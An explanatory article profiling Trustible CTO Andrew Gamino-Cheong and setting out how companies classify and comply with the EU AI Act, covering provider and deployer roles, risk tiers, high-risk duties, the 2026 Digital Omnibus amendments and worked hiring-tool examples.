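# Andrew Gamino-Cheong on complying with the EU AI Act

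## Who Andrew Gamino-Cheong is, and what the AI Act regulates

Andrew Gamino-Cheong is a machine-learning engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Trustible, a company in Washington, DC, that sells software for AI governance. AI governance means the internal rules, reviews and records that control how an organisation uses artificial intelligence. He and his company advise organisations on complying with several sets of rules, including the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the European Union's general law on AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act applies to many companies with no office in Europe, including customers of US software firms like Trustible.

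### Career and publications

Before Trustible, Gamino-Cheong spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote, a company that analyses policymaking. His speaker biography, BBB National Programs' *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, says he was a software engineer, technical lead and engineering director there, and worked on data collection, search infrastructure and a shared machine-learning platform. Qwoted's *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, a profile with a selection of his press comments, adds that he built AI systems to analyse how policy gets made. He is also a non-resident affiliate of Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute. He knows first-hand how AI systems are built and how they change, but neither profile mentions legal practice, so his reading of a legal text needs the same checking as any other engineer's.

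His public comments on AI risk go back at least to August 2023, when the podcaster Scot Pansing interviewed him about a Trustible white paper on generative AI in AI Quick Bits' *Interview with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, CTO of Trustible*. In July 2024, after Amazon called for countries to align their approaches to responsible AI, he said in PYMNTS's *Amazon's AI Alignment Call Sparks Industry Debate* that the biggest challenge for a company of Amazon's size was that countries "may end up with very different requirements for AI". He gave China's strict rules for foundation models as an example.

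Trustible started its newsletter in January 2024 as a fortnightly publication for people who work in AI governance. It signed the first issue "The Trustible Team", and every issue from January to June 2025 carried the byline Trustible, including one in February that covered enforcement of the AI Act. A third-party directory entry, Reletter's *The Trustible AI Newsletter*, lists Gamino-Cheong as one of the writers, with Tanner Bokor and John Hopkins-Gillispie, but does not show who wrote which issue. Opinions in the newsletter therefore belong to the company, as do those in unsigned guides on its blog. Trustible also uses LinkedIn, but Gamino-Cheong is not always its speaker at events announced there. At the live session on US enforcement announced for 31 January 2024, the company's speaker was John Heflin, its director of policy.

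The first issue, published in January 2024 before the EU had adopted the AI Act, stated that the Act "requires worker consultation before deploying high-risk AI systems". The European Parliament's 2023 draft did contain such a duty, but the final text is weaker. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and leaves any duty to consult them to other EU and national law. A compliance team that relied on the first issue would have planned for the wrong obligation.

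### His approach to AI governance

He gave a fuller account of his views in March 2026 in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with him and Gerald Kierce, Trustible's chief executive. CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a US body that writes frameworks for the use of AI in healthcare. It was Kierce who called Trustible's product a kind of "TurboTax for AI governance" and said that risk often depends more on the use than on the model.

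Gamino-Cheong's own answers are mostly about what happens after a use of AI is approved. He said many organisations have built an intake process, in which a committee reviews proposed uses of AI, but he thinks governance has to cover the whole life of the system. A company that deployed AI a year ago may now need to replace or reassess its models, for instance to support agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Suppliers often disclose little about what changed between model versions, so customers have to run their own assessments. He also wants continuing monitoring and feedback, and he wants staff to learn to recognise the different types of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

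His other main point was that most governance teams already have protections in place, particularly for privacy and security, but do not always record them as mitigations of AI risk. Once they do, he said, a team that feared twenty risks "might only need to focus on two or three". He offered those numbers as an illustration, without customer data to support them. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it only partly applies to the AI Act, because the provider of a high-risk system has to meet every applicable requirement and document that it has done so, even if its existing controls already deal well with the underlying risk.

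He takes a similar position in undated comments collected by Qwoted, favouring a risk-based approach with quick adoption of low-risk uses and closer assessment of high-risk ones. On employment he is stricter than the AI Act, which permits AI in decisions on dismissal or discipline but treats it as high-risk. He said such decisions "should never be done by AI".

### What Trustible sells

Trustible sells software for the work that Gamino-Cheong recommends. According to *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of tools, the product keeps an inventory of an organisation's uses of AI, identifies the risks of each use, suggests mitigations and helps generate the documents needed to pass an audit. The OECD says it neither vets nor endorses the tools in the catalogue. Trustible raised $4.6 million in seed funding in June 2025. CHAI, which counts Trustible as a member,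 interviewed the two founders and asked them no hard questions.

Gamino-Cheong therefore has a financial interest in readers believing that governance is continuous, that it covers every use of AI, and that a spreadsheet is not enough. That is a reason to check his advice, but it is not evidence that the advice is wrong. Anyone can compare his claims about legal duties with the text of the law, so his interest matters more where his advice goes beyond the text. For example, he recommends an inventory, but no article of the AI Act obliges a company to list all its uses of AI. The recommendation is sound as a method, because a company that does not know which AI systems it runs can hardly work out which ones the Act covers. A small firm with four AI tools can follow it without buying anything.

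### A product-safety law

The core of the AI Act follows the method the EU has long used to regulate goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislature writes broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies turn them into technical standards. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, in some cases with an outside body, then puts the CE mark on it and sells it. National authorities then police the market. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, published in 2025, the US law professors Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer body of technical standards. They also question treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. The objection has some force, because an inspector can test a lift before anyone rides in it, whereas the harm from a tool that scores benefit claims depends heavily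 on what officials do with the scores.

The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which give the reasons for the law, attribute a heavier compliance burden than the legislature had expected to late standards and late national preparations. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) records that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. It postponed the high-risk rules and changed some other duties. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns companies against reading the amending law as a suspension of the Act or as wholesale deregulation.

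### Who and what the Act covers

The AI Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Under Article 2, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. For example, the Act covers a firm in Ohio that scores job applicants for an employer in Lyon, even if the software never leaves Ohio. It does not cover exclusively military, defence and national security uses, or systems built solely for scientific research. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity have no duties as users. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall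 under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A model is a component of a system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models that produce its answers are models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and go into many different systems. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the drafters added these rules late and that the rules depart from the product-safety scheme. A narrow model, such as one that only predicts loan defaults, has no separate rules, and the Act regulates it through the system that contains it.

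In one of his remarks on Qwoted, Gamino-Cheong said of this boundary that many suppliers of language models would love their customers to fine-tune a model or connect it to their own documents, because doing so "radically shifts a lot of product liability". Product liability, the law of compensation for defective goods, is separate from the AI Act, but a company that builds on someone else's model has to work out which responsibilities it has taken on under both laws.

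The AI Act distinguishes two main roles, provider and deployer, and places most duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting. If a hospital buys a triage tool, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital builds the tool itself and runs it under its own name, it is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The Act also covers importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers.

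### The four risk tiers

Lawyers and consultants usually sort AI systems under the Act into four tiers, although the Act does not set out such a list itself.

Prohibited practices are at the top. One example is the "nudification" application, which produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Omnibus added this ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so an advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with a badly protected image generator has not broken it.

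Most of the Act's text concerns the next tier, high-risk systems. Software that ranks job applicants is a standard example. A system enters this tier through a listed product safety law or through Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its provider must then meet requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

Systems in the third tier are subject to transparency duties under Article 50. A company that puts a customer-service chatbot on the market must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. GRIP's *Building trust in AI through compliance and good governance* suggests that Article 50 may affect more organisations than almost any other provision. High-risk systems can also have this duty, as with a chatbot that interviews job candidates.

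All other AI systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and have no requirements specific to their tier. Their providers and deployers still have a duty on AI literacy, which applies to every tier. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The staff training that Gamino-Cheong recommends therefore now goes somewhat beyond the general rule.

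### Enforcers and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them when EU institutions use AI. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, and legal references to the Office mean the Commission. The EU AI Act Newsletter explains that the Office can demand access to a model, require its provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall the model. The 2024 text also gave the Office powers over systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, reports that the amending deal strengthened the Office further. Individuals can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the Act.

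Articles 99 and 101 set the maximum fines. For most companies the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties of providers and deployers, including high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |
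| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

A company with a turnover of €2 billion that engages in a prohibited practice therefore risks a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower figure instead of the higher one, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000 for the same breach.

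## Deciding which role and risk tier apply to each use

For each use of AI, a company's duties under the AI Act depend on whether the company is the system's provider or deployer and on the system's risk tier. The inventory that Gamino-Cheong recommends is the starting point for determining both.

### Making the inventory

In September 2025 Gamino-Cheong was listed as a speaker on a panel about this task at a Boston conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The programme entry, IAPP's *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), describes the intake process as the foundation of any inventory that a company can maintain. According to the entry, business teams give poor answers or avoid the intake form if it requires too much information, and reviewers miss context they need if it requires too little. The entry favours a tiered process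 that quickly identifies high-risk uses and reserves the longer questions for them. Trustible sponsored the session, and the entry does not attribute these views to a particular speaker.

A tiered process works for the AI Act only if the short first form includes the questions that determine the legal class. These questions cover who built the system, under whose name it runs, what the supplier says it is for, what staff actually do with it, whether it scores or ranks individual people, and whether the company has changed it.

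Trustible's software lists uses of AI rather than tools, which suits the Act fairly well. A general assistant that writes product descriptions for one department and sorts job applications for another needs two entries. However, the legal test starts from the intended purpose, which is what the provider says the system is for, and a customer may use it differently. An inventory should record both the intended purpose and the actual use, because a customer that departs from the stated purpose can take on the provider's duties.

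Borderline software belongs on the list too, at least until someone has decided whether it is AI. The deciding feature in Article 3's definition is inference. A tool that has learned from past hires what a promising CV looks like is making inferences, whereas a filter that rejects every application without a driving licence only applies a rule that a person wrote. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add little to the Act's own wording, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Anything built on a large language model almost certainly qualifies, while basic data processing and simple prediction systems do not. The firm can find no clear line for much of the statistical and decision-support software in between.

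### Prohibited practices and the two routes to high risk

The first legal check is against Article 5, because no safeguard makes a prohibited practice lawful. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, manipulation, and untargeted scraping of facial images. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, covers "nudification" applications and child sexual abuse material, which Abreu Advogados count as two separate bans. An ordinary employer is most likely to be affected by the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception for medical and safety reasons. A system that relies on this exception is lawful under Article 5 but normally high-risk.

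Article 6 provides two routes to high-risk status. The product route applies if the AI system is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example of a safety component is AI in robot-assisted surgery. This route does not apply if the manufacturer may assess the product without an outside body.

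The other route is Annex III. The most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. Slaughter and May still cited it as a draft in September. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities to start from it, and advises any company that departs from it to keep a written record of its reasons.

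Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses listed, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive. In employment, the list covers recruitment and selection, decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance. It does not cover a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements or an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy. Credit scoring is listed only for natural persons, so a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk.

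General-purpose products are harder to classify. If a provider presents its product as suited to almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material or examples promote it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the draft significantly broadens the practical scope of the high-risk rules, which seems right for general-purpose products. A vendor that markets a "do anything" assistant now has to either narrow its sales pitch or meet the high-risk requirements.

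### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can take a system with an Annex III use out of the high-risk tier if one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. These exceptions are not available on the product route. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Labelling documents as useful or less useful to the assessor |
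| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, with proper human review before any change | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Auditing them while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

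The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. A system must fit one of the four descriptions and must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A general argument that it is unlikely to hurt anyone is not enough. If a provider divides a product into modules that each look harmless, the Commission assesses the combination as one system if its joint output influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to linked AI agents. Slaughter and May point out that this does not tell a company where one system ends and the next begins.

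Human review does not by itself change a system's risk class either. Gamino-Cheong says AI should never decide on dismissal or discipline. In his comments on Qwoted, he calls for AI to support human judgment in HR, not replace it, for transparency about the data that goes into the system, and for proper training of HR staff. He also warns of human bias. This advice is sensible, and the Act itself requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an employer that keeps a person in charge of every decision may still be using a high-risk system. The European Commission counts a system as making employment decisions even when a manager formally decides, if the manager relies significantly on its output. A tool that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire, without suggesting what to do, can qualify for an exception.

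None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes the term "profiling" from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability, health or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgment about them. Most commercial recruitment software makes such judgments, so in practice the exceptions mainly cover clerical work in hiring, such as scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications.

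The draft exempts a system that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. It describes this as a narrow procedural task under Article 6(3)(d), but point (d) covers preparatory tasks. The result is probably the same, but a provider relying on that example should explain in its own words which exception applies.

Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on an exception to high-risk status must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the record should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, identify the exception and why it applies, and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider must be able to produce this record whenever a market surveillance authority asks. A deployer cannot make the assessment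 for the provider, but it can look the system up in the database before buying.

### How a buyer or reseller becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the duties of a high-risk system's provider to another company if that company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The change of purpose rule can apply to general-purpose tools.

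Substantial modification is the hardest of these to recognise. Article 3(23) defines it as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment, and that affects either the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or its intended purpose. If the instructions allow customers to set their own search criteria, doing so is presumably not a substantial modification. Retraining the ranking model on the customer's own hiring records may well be one, unless the provider planned for it. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model can also make a company the provider of that model, under separate rules. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on Article 25.

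The original supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but under Article 25(2) it normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply. It has no duty to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that repurposes such a tool could therefore take on all of a provider's duties with little of the documentation needed to meet them.

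*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a practitioners' article by Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), describes two companies whose cases show how uncertain roles can be even before anyone changes a system's purpose. One, an IT firm, sells a platform of chatbots under its own name. The chatbots run on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the firm adapts only with prompts and retrieval, a technique that lets the model consult a customer's documents. The firm concluded that it was the provider of an AI system, but not a high-risk one, because its usage policy excluded high-risk uses and technical measures limited them. The other, Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells agents to banks and insurers, adapts existing models in much the same way but, relying on a law firm's opinion, considers itself a distributor for most of its clients.

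The IT firm's answer fits the Act better, because a company that combines a model, prompts and data connections into a product and sells it under its own name has developed an AI system on any ordinary reading of Article 3. Both companies also rely on having excluded high-risk uses, but they reached their conclusions before the 2026 draft made such exclusions harder to rely on. A supplier to banks would now want to check that its sales material doesn't suggest using the agents to score loan applicants.

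### Three cases

An employer that buys a tool to transcribe and summarise meetings is a deployer, and its use is minimal risk because summarising a meeting is not an Annex III use. Any duty to mark the generated text under Article 50 falls on the vendor. The use becomes high-risk if the tool also rates how much each employee contributes and managers use the ratings in appraisals, because the tool then monitors and evaluates performance. The vendor is the provider if it sells that function, but the employer may become the provider if it creates the function itself by feeding transcripts into a general assistant that was not high-risk, because this changes the assistant's purpose. A function that infers employees' emotions from their voices would be prohibited unless it served a medical or safety reason. The European Commission does not regard analysing typed text for tone as using biometric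 data, so a tool that examines only wording falls outside the emotion-recognition rules, though not necessarily the rules on monitoring workers.

A retailer's customer chatbot is in the transparency tier, so Article 50 requires its provider to make clear that it is a machine. The retailer's role depends on who had the bot developed. A retailer that uses a vendor's bot under the vendor's name is a deployer. If the retailer built the bot on a language model, or commissioned it, and runs it under its own name, it is the provider. The role is less clear if the retailer puts its logo on a ready-made bot, because Article 25's rebranding rule covers only high-risk systems. The contract should at least state who ensures that customers are told the bot is a machine. The tier changes if the bot starts to judge people. A bot that explains loan products is in the transparency tier, but one designed to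 assess customers' creditworthiness or score job applicants' answers is also high-risk.

The CV-ranking tool is the simplest case to classify. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a nearly identical product, which compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5" that recruiters can override. The tool also profiles applicants, so it can't qualify for an exception. The vendor is the provider, and the employer will have a deployer's duties from December 2027. If the tool only put CVs into a searchable database without scoring them, the provider could rely on an exception. A similar tool that applicants used themselves to find suitable vacancies would be outside Annex III, since the employer would have no part in it.

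The employer becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on the ranking tool or substantially modifies it. It may also become the provider without buying any recruitment software, if its recruiters routinely ask a general assistant to rank applicants even though the vendor has clearly excluded use in hiring. If the vendor has not excluded that use consistently, then under the draft the assistant would be high-risk from the start and the vendor would be its provider. The recruiters do the same thing in both cases, so someone in procurement has to read what the vendor says about hiring.

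Gamino-Cheong also commented on Qwoted about the business-data company Crunchbase, which claimed 95% accuracy for its AI. He said that classification models commonly do well on past data and then perform "terribly" on new cases. A CV-ranking model trained on earlier hires has the same weakness. An employer should ask the vendor for results on applicants the model has never seen, because the tool's legal classification does not measure how well it works.

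### How misclassification arises and who notices it

Some errors occur when a provider writes careful instructions but lets its sales team promise more, or assumes that a human reviewer keeps the product out of the high-risk tier. A customer may also approve a tool for one purpose and not review it again when the supplier adds a scoring function or another department finds a new use. Gamino-Cheong's insistence on governing a system after its approval has its most direct legal value in these customer cases. A company can repeat the short intake questions whenever the supplier announces a new function, and periodically ask departments what they use each tool for.

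Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk and require the provider to bring it into compliance. They can also fine the provider if it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. A dated, honest record of the classification is therefore valuable even if the authority disagrees with its conclusion.

The EU database will be of limited help to authorities. It shows systems whose providers accepted that Annex III applied and then claimed an exception, but a provider that never considered Annex III, or wrongly decided that its product was outside it, does not register anything. The authority would have to learn of such a system another way, such as from a rejected applicant's complaint. A customer may notice sooner if its inventory shows that staff are ranking people with what the supplier calls a writing assistant.

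## What high-risk systems require, and by when

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties under the AI Act because it designs, trains and tests the system. The deployer's duties concern how its staff use the system and what it tells the people affected. Both sets of duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

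### What the provider must build and write down

Article 9, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis as customers use the system. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. For example, if a vendor finds that its CV-ranking tool marks down applicants with career breaks, it could stop the tool from using gaps in employment and then check whether the scores still differ. Providers must set their metrics and thresholds before testing, so they can't pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

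Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, which could be a problem for a tool trained on American CVs and sold in Poland. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which may require sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows them to use sensitive data for this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It also requires safeguards such as access controls and deletion. Deployers can now rely on the same rule, so an employer may use sensitive data to test its own shortlists for bias, although Article 4a does not oblige it to.

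The system itself must record events automatically in logs. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Its design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks, such as tampering with the training data. A ranking tool that keeps learning from recruiters' choices also needs protection against feedback loops, in which its skewed rankings influence what it learns next.

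The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and any changes the provider has planned. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. The technical documentation is much longer. The provider writes it before sale and keeps it up to date so that authorities can check compliance. Small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to produce. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as larger firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

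Providers also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents. It must set out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the Act lets the company decide who those people are.

### Assessment, registration and monitoring after sale

For most Annex III systems, including those used in hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body must assess biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. The CE mark on a CV-ranking tool is therefore the vendor's own declaration of compliance, so an employer can't assume anyone independent has tested the tool.

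The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers itself and the system in the EU database. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The provider must also collect evidence from the system's use under a post-market monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III deadline. Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A ranking tool that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident without physically harming anyone.

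The Omnibus still requires providers to register systems they have taken out of the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, shortens the registration form by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A buyer can still see which exception the provider relied on, but has to ask the provider for its reasons.

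### What the deployer must do

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article from before the delay, identifies "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among deployers. It advises companies to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and how they escalate problems.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which the Omnibus left unchanged, sets out deployers' duties. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the ranking would not meet that standard. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

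The deployer must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

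A deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. This duty is separate from an employer's duty to notify workers and their representatives. External applicants are not yet workers, so only the first duty covers them. An employer that also ranks internal candidates for promotion must give both notices.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this for Annex III systems other than those in critical infrastructure. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI is therefore covered, while a private retailer using the same tool normally is not. The duty also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring of individuals or for risk assessment and pricing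 in life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who may be harmed, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

Since the Omnibus, a deployer can refer to its existing data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the work. This fits Gamino-Cheong's advice to record existing privacy and security protections as mitigations of AI risk.

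### The file for a bought CV-ranking tool

The table below assumes that a private employer buys a CV-ranking tool that first goes on the market after 2 December 2027, and uses it unmodified under the vendor's name.

| Document | Who prepares it | Minimum retention under the AI Act | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality management records | Vendor | 10 years from market launch | Before sale |
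| EU declaration of conformity | Vendor | 10 years from market launch | Before sale |
| Entry in the EU database | Vendor | None set | Before sale |
| Instructions for use | Vendor, for the employer | None set for the employer | With the tool |
| Names and training of the people overseeing the tool | Employer | None set | Before first use |
| Notice to workers and their representatives | Employer | None set | Before first use at work |
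| Notice to applicants | Employer | None set | Sensibly, when they apply |
| Automatic logs | The tool; vendor and employer each keep those they control | Six months | From first use |
| Monitoring notes and incident reports | Employer and vendor | None set for the employer's notes | During use |
| Data protection impact assessment, where data protection law requires one | Employer, using the vendor's instructions | None set | Before processing starts, already today |

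The ten years run from the tool's launch, so if the vendor launches it in January 2028 and an employer buys it in 2036, the vendor has to keep its file for only two more years. Six months of logs may not be enough if a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim later than that. The employer should check the national time limit for such claims, and then whether data protection law allows it to keep the logs that long.

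The employer's first document should be a short record of what the tool is for, which manager is responsible for it, who oversees it and who can switch it off. The Act doesn't prescribe this form, but the notices and training depend on this information. The responsible manager should probably be the head of recruitment rather than someone in the legal department, because recruiters will be the first to see odd rankings.

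The Act entitles the employer to the instructions for use but not to the vendor's technical documentation, so the employer has to get anything more through the contract. Useful terms would include a copy of the declaration of conformity, test results for different groups of applicants, the ability to export logs, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Such notice would address Gamino-Cheong's complaint that suppliers disclose little about what changed between versions. Trustible listed "the case for semantic versioning in AI" among the topics of an April 2025 newsletter. Semantic versioning is a software numbering system that shows whether a release contains major or minor changes. It would help an employer decide when to review a tool again, but a version number cannot determine whether a change is legally a substantial modification.

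Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers of models and other components, setting out the information and access the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule subject to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Some companies already follow ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both can help with policies, responsibilities and risk reviews, but neither replaces the conformity assessment. A provider that does not fully apply the EU's harmonised standards must record in its quality management system how else it complies. It would still have to produce evidence for the specific tool, such as results on representative applicants.

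### The calendar after the Omnibus

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and the original AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, with the weaker AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on "nudification" applications and child sexual abuse material |
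| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on conformity assessment and registration are in a later section, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. They have no practical effect yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply.

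Advice published before July 2026 often gives the wrong deadline. The IAPP article recommended that companies plan for 2 August 2026 unless the law changed, and the law has since changed. The article's advice on collecting evidence is still good, and employers now have more time to follow it.

The transparency duties, including the one for chatbots, started in August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the system only assists with standard editing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people who are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

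Only the marking duty had a grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the other transparency duties were not deferred. A retailer's chatbot from 2024 therefore had to comply by August 2026.

The weaker AI literacy duty also applies now. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers need not guarantee that any individual has a particular level of knowledge. A company that planned to test all staff because it had to "ensure" literacy can choose something lighter, such as guidance suited to each role. From December 2027, the people who oversee a CV-ranking tool will need more than that, because Article 26 separately requires them to be competent and trained.

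### Tools already on the market

An employer that uses an older CV-ranking tool may have none of the high-risk duties even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exempts deployers as well as providers. According to the recitals, the date the first unit went on the market counts for the whole "type and model". A vendor that launches a tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

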